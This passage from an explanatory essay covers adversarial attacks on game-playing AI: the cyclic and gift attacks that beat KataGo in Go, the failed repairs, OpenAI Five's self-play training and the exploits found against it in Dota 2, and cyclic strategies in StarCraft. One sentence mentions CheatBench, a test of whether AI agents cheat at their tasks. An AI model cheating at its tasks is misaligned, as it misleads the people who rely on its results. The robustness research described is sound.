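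The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. If the ring runs out of liberties (the empty points next to it), KataGo loses the whole ring at once, and usually the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started the small inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, when the adversary closed the last way out. A player with a few months' experience might have found one of these moves. Capturing the inner group, which has few liberties and no means of defence, is usually enough to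 save the ring.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game and often collapses just one move before the capture. This is a clear example of the kind of strange play that consists of a non-human blunder.

### How often it works, and against whom

The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary version with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. If we score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays each colour equally often, the value of Go is zero. The adversary then averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, per game. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, which is the exploitability of a rock-paper-scissors player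 who always chooses rock.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the weakness. The adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at one million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move at 1,600 visits, and found that 500,000 visits corrected eight of them. But after training against victims with more search, the adversary had learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. In five positions from games it won against KataGo at one million visits, KataGo did not find a saving move even with a billion visits.

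The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on the public KGS server. It had no accurate model of its human opponents, which may have hurt its results a little. So an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in existence, whereas Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

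Two other Go programs that learned by self-play share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone. The project's *Human games* page records six more wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Since a person can learn the attack from examples, it must be a general strategy rather than a memorised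 sequence of moves.

### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He wrote a set of positions containing rings, many nearly identical except for the number of liberties, and started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against repaired versions, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

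Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair further and tried two of their own. They attacked the KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. One adversary found a new attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back in this shape, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the "superko" rule forbids, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A second adversary beat the same network with a new kind of ring.

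Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the new ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

Their second repair alternated between training a defender and training an adversary over nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82 per cent against itself to preserve its general strength. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in over 95 per cent of games. The final defender also beat every earlier adversary.

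The defender still lost to new adversaries. The last adversary in the series, which no defender had trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary without using the first eight defenders, and it learned the "atari" attack, named after the Go term for a threat to capture on the next move. This adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture while the defender builds a long ring with gaps that normally connect safely. When the adversary threatens to cut through one of the gaps, the defender fills it, which removes the ring's last escape. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

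The remaining repair was to replace the network's architecture. KataGo's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can relate any part of the board to any other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer on its own self-play games. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

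The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues and the compute used to train each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. The first row's share of KataGo's training compute is 10 per cent instead of 14 because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more compute to train than Wang and colleagues did.

| Program under attack | Attack | Adversary's win rate, by victim's visits per move | Adversary's compute as a share of victim's |
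|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions added | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions added | Cyclic, new ring shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
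| Defender after nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, opening with several passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The nine rounds most clearly increased the compute needed to attack the defender, at least when it searches deeply. The last adversary had used 7,337 GPU-days in total, over three times as much as the original, and won less often. Both adversaries from outside the series failed almost completely at 4,096 visits. With little search, the defender was no harder to beat than before. The atari adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo. The defender also became slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

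Adding ring positions to self-play increased the compute needed for an attack by less. The adversary with the larger ring had used 3,671 GPU-days, but all but 293 of these had gone into the earlier adversary it started from. An attacker who had kept the earlier adversary could therefore beat the new KataGo with less than 1 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's figure of 467 per cent is high only because the transformer had so little training. It was trained for 563 GPU-days, and retraining the adversary against it took 409.

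Pelrine repeated several of these attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring, and he found the transformer the easiest to beat. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo had a single visit per move.

KataGo has continued to change since these tests. The project began releasing larger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Version 1.16.5, from May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, used version 1.18.2 that September, with a network of the same design as those of December 2023 and May 2024. We cannot tell from these releases whether a newly trained adversary would still beat KataGo, but the transformer result gives little reason to expect that a change of architecture alone would prevent it.

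### Why rings?

One explanation, which Wu argues for in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, is that self-play almost never produces rings. Self-play covers ordinary fights between groups fairly well, but it gives the network too few examples of rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them. If this is right, training on some kinds of ring should fix the weakness for those kinds but not for others, which is what happened after each repair. Any network trained on games with few rings should also have the weakness, whatever its architecture.

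Other gaps in KataGo's play fit this explanation. KataGo starts about 14 per cent of its self-play games from positions that self-play seldom reaches, partly to correct its handling of a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained their transformer, which played two games against the professional Ryan Li. It lost the first, in which Li played the Flying Dagger, and won the second, in which Li agreed to avoid it. Wu explains the gift attack similarly. The superko rule almost never changes the value of a position, and the network's output in the gift attack positions doesn't vary with the rule.

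But rings are rare in human games too, and beginners still handle them correctly. Rarity can explain why training didn't correct the network's mistake, but not why the network makes it in the first place.

Wu has also suggested, as Wang and colleagues report, that the network may judge a group's safety by passing information along its stones and adding up liberties on the way. In a ring-shaped group, the information would return to its starting point, and the network would count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties, counted three times, would look as safe as a group with fifteen. KataGo receives liberty counts as an input from ordinary code, so the error would have to lie in the network's longer-range judgement of safety.

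If this account is right, breaking the ring should remove the error, even if nothing else about the position changes. Wu argues in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that it does. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the best moves and the safety of every group the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The transformer made the same error on a board of only 11 × 11 points, giving White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent.

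These tests are good evidence that the loop itself triggers the mistake, but much weaker evidence for double counting, because nobody has found the count inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of KataGo's 26th layer that react strongly to whether a ring is complete. Training on ring positions changes these parts in a similar way. But the differences begin in earlier layers, so these parts may only reflect an error made elsewhere.

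Another proposed explanation is the convolutional architecture. *Beyond the Board* explains that the transformer experiment was run because a network built from local operations may struggle with patterns larger than the area it can process at once. If that were the cause, a transformer trained in the same way should not have the weakness. The transformer did have it, so convolution can't be a necessary cause. The result also rules out a version of Wu's mechanism in which the double counting depends on convolution, although a transformer could learn to pass information along a group in a similar way. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

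The architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, starting from 24 positions in which the original adversary had got KataGo to form a ring. Over 720 games, the convolutional network lost 70 per cent and ResTNet lost 24 per cent. ResTNet also judged 80 per cent of ladders correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the convolutional network. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and KataGo also looked safe against the original adversary until somebody trained a new one.

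Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19 × 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as the likely remaining cause once convolution is ruled out, but elsewhere in their paper they allow that the cause may be deep learning more generally. The result from Ju and colleagues supports the broader explanation, but only weakly, because their networks were small and they did not test self-play networks of the same size on these positions.

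Self-play at least fails to correct the weakness. The transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the finished cyclic attack worked poorly against an early version of KataGo, apparently because that version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring. A stronger player stops making these moves, which helps it against ordinary opponents but lets this adversary capture the ring.

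Training KataGo against its past versions as well would probably not help much, because nothing in their training encouraged them to build rings either. The missing positions have to come from an opponent that plays to reach them.

### Were the nine rounds a small league?

The contest between defenders and adversaries had the two main roles of a league, a strong agent and an exploiter, but only one of each at a time. The defender played 82 per cent of its new games against itself, 18 per cent against the newest exploiter and none against older ones. Earlier games against the older exploiters stayed in its training data. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but think it helps to explain why each defender could still beat those exploiters. The defender lost because each new exploiter found a kind of ring that it had not yet learned to handle, not because it forgot old answers as it learned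 new ones.

There are a great many kinds of rings, and Wu lists some of the ways they differ, such as their size, the empty space they enclose, and whether the group inside is alive. He expects any one adversary to settle on the first flaw that works, with no incentive to look for others. In the nine rounds, each adversary also started from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. A person would see only minor differences between these attacks and, knowing how to beat one, could almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn nearly every variation separately.

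Tseng and colleagues also ran few rounds, partly because training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight won few games once the defender had 16 visits or more, so the defenders that followed them had weak attacks to learn from. The defenders started from a finished KataGo network that had taken about 21,700 GPU-days to train, and their own training added 282, little more than 1 per cent. That is too little to show what a program would learn if it had faced exploiters from the beginning.

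Both research teams suggest leagues and policy-space response oracles as remedies, but neither tested them. These methods might produce a wider range of attacks, but if the network still learned each kind of ring separately, a league that added exploiters one at a time would still have the same long list of rings to cover.

### Similar searches outside Go

Gleave and colleagues had already used this approach on simulated humanoid robots that learned to compete by self-play. They trained adversaries that could beat the robots, often by changing the robots' actions only slightly. But Tseng and colleagues note that these robots performed below human level, so their weakness may have reflected limited skill. This doubt is why researchers attacked a program as strong as KataGo.

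*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a later method that its developers applied to simulated football. MADRID searches directly for situations in which a given program plays badly, without training an adversary. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which collects many different solutions instead of refining a single best one. This could be an advantage over the Go attacks, in which each adversary learned to exploit only one flaw.

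## Dota 2: OpenAI Five, trained mostly against its latest self

KataGo learned from games against itself. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, did too, but a fifth of its training games were against its past versions. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and three paths called lanes connect the bases. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own special abilities. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march down the lanes and fight the enemies they meet. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, the Ancient. A game takes about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

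Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network started from random settings, copied no human games and used no search. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

### Drawing the opponents

The latest version of OpenAI Five played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against a past version in the other 20 per cent. Berner and colleagues included the games against past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns only the few strategies it needs to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else.

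Every ten training iterations, the system adds a frozen copy of the agent to a pool of past versions. Each version *i* in the pool has a quality score *q*ᵢ, and the system draws it with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ). A new copy starts with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent beats version *i*, the score falls by

0.01 / (*N* · *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of versions in the pool. If the current agent loses, the score stays the same.

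Suppose the pool holds three versions, with scores of 0, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1 and 0.368, so the probabilities of drawing each version are 42.2, 42.2 and 15.5 per cent. If the current agent beats the third version, that version's score falls by 0.01/(3 × 0.155), or 0.021, and the probability of drawing it drops to 15.3 per cent. A win against the first version would have lowered that version's score by only 0.008.

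Dividing by *p*ᵢ makes up for how rarely the system draws some versions. If the agent beats version *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, the version's score falls on average by *p*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ · 0.01/(*N* · *p*ᵢ) per game against the pool. This simplifies to 0.01 · *w*ᵢ/*N*, so within a given pool the rate depends only on the win rate. For example, a pool of 100 might include one version that the agent always beats and another that it beats 60 per cent of the time. If they start with equal scores and these win rates hold, the gap between their scores reaches 1 after 25,000 games against the pool, and the system then draws the harder opponent 2.7 times as often as the easier one. PFSP has the same aim, but calculates its weights directly from the win rates.

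The distribution of opponents also showed how fast the agent was improving. When it improved quickly, old versions soon stopped winning and their scores fell sharply. Later in training, progress slowed and the agent faced a much wider range of its past versions.

Berner and colleagues describe the method as similar in spirit to fictitious play. Unlike fictitious self-play, it trained OpenAI Five mostly against its latest version, and the remaining games favoured past versions that still won instead of being spread evenly. OpenAI also released the latest policy, not an average of past ones. The convergence theorem for fictitious play therefore doesn't apply.

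Berner and colleagues ran separate experiments on batch size, rewards, the number of heroes and several other settings, but not on the 80/20 split. It is therefore unclear how much the past versions helped, or whether pure self-play would have produced a stranger or more fragile player.

### From group fights to something closer to human play

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well. If the other team avoided them, it fell behind, could not recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes.

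Its play then moved closer to that of people. It began to concentrate gold and experience in its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered resources. Some differences remained in the final version:

- People usually keep a hero in one area of the map for a long time, while OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often.
- People become cautious when a hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five often attacked anyway and seemed to judge the risk very well.
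- People save scarce resources and abilities that take a long time to recharge, in case a better moment comes. OpenAI Five used them readily.

This description comes from the comments of human players, and Berner and colleagues warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously. They also think their reward function probably influenced that style. They report no match rate or KL divergence from human play, although the data for such a comparison existed. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) mentions 5.8 million expert games, which the team gathered with imitation learning in mind.

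OpenAI Five resembled experts in some ways early in its development, without any human games to copy. OpenAI (2018) reports that a version from June 2018 repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. The same version gave unusual amounts of early gold to support heroes, who normally have the lowest priority for it.

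At least one feature of the early style came from the rules of the game. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. In normal Dota 2, the team shared a single courier that could die. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle". They kept bringing healing items, so heroes could continue attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

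The interface may explain the attacks at low health, because exact numbers for every visible hero's health and position make it easier to calculate whether a weakened hero will survive. The reward function may have encouraged the quick spending, because a hero earned reward for collecting gold and kept that reward after the gold was gone. Player.One reports that, in the match against the world champions, the agent paid to bring dead heroes back to life early in the game, when human teams usually save the money. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, attributed this to a general preference of AI for short-term gains. No experiment supports any of these explanations, and all of them could be true.

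An agent can also develop a habit because it works against copies of itself. About three hours before OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot faced one of the best players in the world in 2017, its developers noticed that it was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. In training, it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick, and the problem disappeared.

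### Human choices in the training

The designers built their knowledge of Dota 2 into the training most clearly through the reward. Each hero earned 5 points for winning and many smaller rewards for things players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold, staying healthy and destroying enemy buildings. A hero lost 1 point for dying. To make the game zero-sum, the system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward.

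Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play. Collecting 1,000 gold at the start was therefore worth 6 points to a hero, more than the 5 for winning, but after 30 minutes it was worth only 1.3. Without this adjustment, the agent would have concentrated on the end of the game, when heroes are powerful and gold comes quickly. But the adjustment also meant the designers decided how much an early advantage should count.

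Berner and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI Five whose only reward came from winning or losing. In a small-scale run, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though far more slowly than the version with the full set of rewards. It played less effectively at the start of the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This is the best evidence that the rewards affected playing style as well as learning speed, but it is weak because the win-or-loss version was also less skilled and trained with a longer planning horizon.

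Hand-written scripts bought the items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier. During training, the system varied the shopping lists by deleting some items and adding others that people usually buy for that hero. Training used no other data from human games.

These scripts also caused some odd behaviour. OpenAI Five sometimes placed four wards, which reveal part of the map, on the same spot. During the public games, OpenAI team member nadipity opened a Reddit question session, where the developers explained that a script bought wards whether or not the agent wanted them. They suspected that the agent placed them to free inventory space for better items.

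Other blunders came from gaps in what the agent could see. The Shrapnel ability rains projectiles on an area that people can see on their screens. For a long time, OpenAI Five's input did not include this area, so its heroes walked into it and left only once their health began to fall. The agent also had trouble with the shape of the temporary wall that another ability, Fissure, creates. Perhaps as a result, it gave a low rating to Earthshaker, the hero with that ability, whom people rate more highly.

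OpenAI Five also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and without items that let one player control several units. The team started with heroes that looked easy to learn, mostly ones that attack from a distance and have simple abilities. These human-chosen restrictions did not make the agent's play more human-like and, if anything, made the matches less like the game that professionals practise.

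It is hard to know how well the agent would have played the full game. In short experiments, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17. But when OpenAI tried pools of up to 25 heroes in the main project, the agent's play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

### Five heroes in one lane

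At one stage of the project, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term, but the team missed the gold and experience in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues describe this strategy as a local minimum. If one hero leaves the group while the others stay, the team may do worse at first, so small changes to the policy won't lead the agent to a better plan.

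OpenAI responded by changing the training games instead of the opponents. Each game began by assigning every hero at random to one or more lanes. A hero that strayed from its assigned lanes lost 0.15 points per second until the restriction ended at a randomly chosen time, so the heroes had to practise playing apart.

A later experiment compared training with and without these lane assignments and found little benefit from them. Berner and colleagues conclude that the assignments may have been unnecessary. The experiment measured the agent's skill rating, not how often its heroes grouped together, so it doesn't show whether the assignments made the agent's style more human.

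The Wire observed that the five heroes still seemed reluctant to split up in the agent's losses in August 2018, when the lane assignments had been in use for at least two months. Grouping may not have been a mistake by then, because the agent was exceptionally good at coordinating fights. A developer posting as FakePsyho in the Reddit session argued that self-play made OpenAI Five underestimate the group attack, because it had only faced opponents who could defend against one as well as it could, and human teams could not.

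As well as lane assignments, the system randomised the heroes' starting strength and the line-ups. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, between zero and its full value. Early in training, the agent could not defeat Roshan at full health and would have learned never to try, but in some games the randomisation made Roshan weak enough to kill.

The strongest evidence that randomisation helps comes from the one-against-one bot. In March 2017, an early version beat other programs but handled human opponents poorly. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised the units' speed, health and other properties. When a human tester later found a way to win consistently, the team increased the randomisation and the tester started losing. The bot was improving anyway, but these before-and-after observations suggest that training in unfamiliar situations can make an agent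 more robust even when its opponent is always a copy of itself.

### Matches against professionals

OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018 but beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. The table shows its main matches in that period, as listed by Berner and colleagues.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | One per hero |
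| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | One per hero |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | One per team |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | One per team |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One per team |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | One per team |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | One per team |

The agent lost only one game on 5 August, when the audience deliberately picked a bad combination of heroes for it. OpenAI reports that, before the game began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent.

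OpenAI credits the later victories to eight times as much training compute. The version that faced OG won 99.9 per cent of games against the August 2018 version, although this overstates the improvement because the games used newer rules that the older version had not trained on. Irpan (2019) also points out that OG, despite the title, was then about the eleventh-best team in the world by tournament rating. He doubts that this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams and more training would probably have enabled it to beat the rest.

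### Four days against the public

OpenAI knew from its one-against-one bot that an agent can beat professionals and still be exploitable. The bot beat several top professionals in August 2017, but visitors to a tournament, who played over 1,000 games against it, found three kinds of exploit. In the oddest, a player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map, which the bot could not counter, and it eventually lost its tower.

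From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in a public test called Arena. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams, which gives the 99.4 per cent win rate that OpenAI announced. But human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, some of them straight after choosing heroes. Most probably left because they could no longer win, though a few will have left for other reasons. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0 per cent.

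OpenAI Five's 42 losses were unevenly distributed. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first came after 459 games, and that one team won ten games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that three other teams won three in a row. These figures can't all be right if 29 teams won at least once, because there would then be at least 44 losses.

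ONE Esports reports that the team with ten straight wins mostly avoided group fights and spread out to attack buildings in different lanes. The players also intercepted enemy creeps before they could reach the team's base. This weakened OpenAI Five's attacks, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them. The players used invisibility to escape, and to attack a building and leave before the agent could respond. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed, as OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

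The method amounts to avoiding the group fights that OpenAI Five was best at. Early in its training, the agent had lost to opponents who similarly avoided fights and got far ahead. If its copies and past versions rarely played this way, it would have had little practice against a human team that kept doing so, just as KataGo had little practice with rings. No one has checked how often such play occurred in the training games, so this is a guess. The scripts are another possible cause. Brockman called them a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

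The agent could not adapt during the event either. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched learning off, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. This helped the human players, but a test of exploitability requires it, because exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy.

The team that won ten games in a row probably had a method that beat OpenAI Five more often than not, because a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. If the method would win three quarters of its games in the long run, it would average 0.5 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and OpenAI Five's exploitability would be at least 0.5. This is consistent with OpenAI Five's low overall loss rate, because most teams never found the method or could not carry it out.

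Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. The skill of the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five supports this, since their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and 5,500 was around the 99th percentile in 2018. By contrast, the adversary that beat KataGo was a novice by human standards. But the KataGo attackers spent thousands of GPU-days training it against a frozen copy of KataGo, while Arena players spent an average of two and a half hours before OpenAI closed public access.

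Arena also let people play on the same team as OpenAI Five, in over 34,000 further games. In training, its teammates had always been copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised by how well it worked with people. Testers said they felt supported by the bots. These impressions don't show how much stronger the team would have been with five copies of the agent.

### The retrained agent

During the ten months of training, OpenAI changed the network, the inputs and the rules of the game more than twenty times, each time adapting the existing agent instead of starting again. To check how this had affected the result, Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

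Rerun won 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, that is an average of 0.96 per game, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least about 0.96. By this measure, the result is as bad for OpenAI Five as the adversary's attack was for KataGo. But Rerun never trained to beat OpenAI Five. It learned in the same way, against itself and its own past versions, and seems simply to have become a better player, whereas KataGo's adversary lost to amateurs. The same exploitability can therefore come from a general lack of skill or from one specific blind spot, and only the blind spot would count as a non-human blunder.

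Rerun's victory shows that OpenAI Five was nowhere near an equilibrium and still had a great deal of room for improvement after beating the world champions, but not that Rerun was any harder to exploit with the right strategy. Rerun had the same kind of opponents, rewards and scripts, so it may well have had the same trouble with teams that split up and avoided fights. It never played against the public, and Berner and colleagues report no attempt to train an exploiter against it.

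Rerun and OpenAI Five came to judge the game similarly. When Berner and colleagues replayed the first game against OG, successive versions of Rerun estimated chances of winning that were closer and closer to OpenAI Five's. The two agents had trained on separate self-play games, so their agreement did not come from shared experience. It could reflect real features of Dota 2, or just the rewards, scripts and network design that both agents used.

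## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's league and its use of human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from almost a million human games and then trained in a league that included exploiters. OpenAI Five, by contrast, copied no human games and trained only against itself and its past versions.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources for buildings, fighting units and research. A player with no buildings left loses. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Games last about ten minutes. Both players act at the same time, and neither can see what the other is building without sending a unit to look.

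### Armies that beat each other in a circle

StarCraft players have to start building an army before they know what the opponent is building. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 blog post about the finished system, shows why this matters with three Protoss units, none of which is the best choice against every opponent. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals because Void Rays fly and Immortals can't shoot at flying units.

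Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate circles like this from differences in skill. They write φ(*v*, *w*) for how well agent *v* does against agent *w*, where a positive number is a win for *v*, so φ(*w*, *v*) = −φ(*v*, *w*). In a transitive game, every agent has a rating *f*, and φ(*v*, *w*) is the difference between the two ratings, *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). In a cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some agents always come with losses to others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

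Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. An agent's rating is its average result against all three agents, counting zero against itself, so A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1. From the ratings alone, we would expect A to beat B by 0.1, B to beat C by 0.1 and A to beat C by 0.2. Subtracting these expected results from the real ones leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4. The cycle affects these results more than skill does, and a table of ratings would not show it.

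Self-play works in a transitive game because getting better against one opponent means getting better against all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple cyclic game to show how self-play can fail. Each agent is a point on a disc, and agent *v*'s payoff against agent *w* is *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. An agent on the rim beats any other rim agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any less than half a turn clockwise. An agent trained by self-play beats its current version by moving clockwise. Once it has moved more than half a turn, it loses to the version it started from.

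### The spinning top

In most games that people play for fun, some strategies are stronger overall, and some beat each other in circles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that these two parts typically combine in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each level represents how much the strategies there beat each other in circles. The shape is wide in the middle because players of middling skill have many different styles, each good against some and bad against others. It narrows toward the top because style matters less among the strongest players, and skill decides most games. It is also narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

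Czarnecki and colleagues prove that circles of strategies, in which each beats the next, can be enormous. If each player can use early moves to signal *n* bits of information while either player can still win, it is possible to construct 2ⁿ strategies that beat each other in any pattern, including one circle containing all of them. Each strategy signals its own identity, reads the opponent's, looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. Go players can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on separate halves of the board. StarCraft players can signal 36,000 bits in ten minutes, at 60 tiny actions a second.

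Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play like this, so we can learn little from the proof about circles among competent strategies. They therefore also looked for the shape in real play. For several small games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, they created about 1,000 search programs of varying strength and played them against each other. They calculated a Nash equilibrium of the whole set, removed the strategies it used, and repeated this with the rest. The number removed in each round measures the width at that level, and it was largest at the middle levels. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

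The same small games show why a varied pool of opponents can help. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with another that beat the population on average. They always chose the weakest strategy that qualified, to make the test hard. Small populations cycled among strategies, but in almost all the games, populations above a certain size reached the strongest ones.

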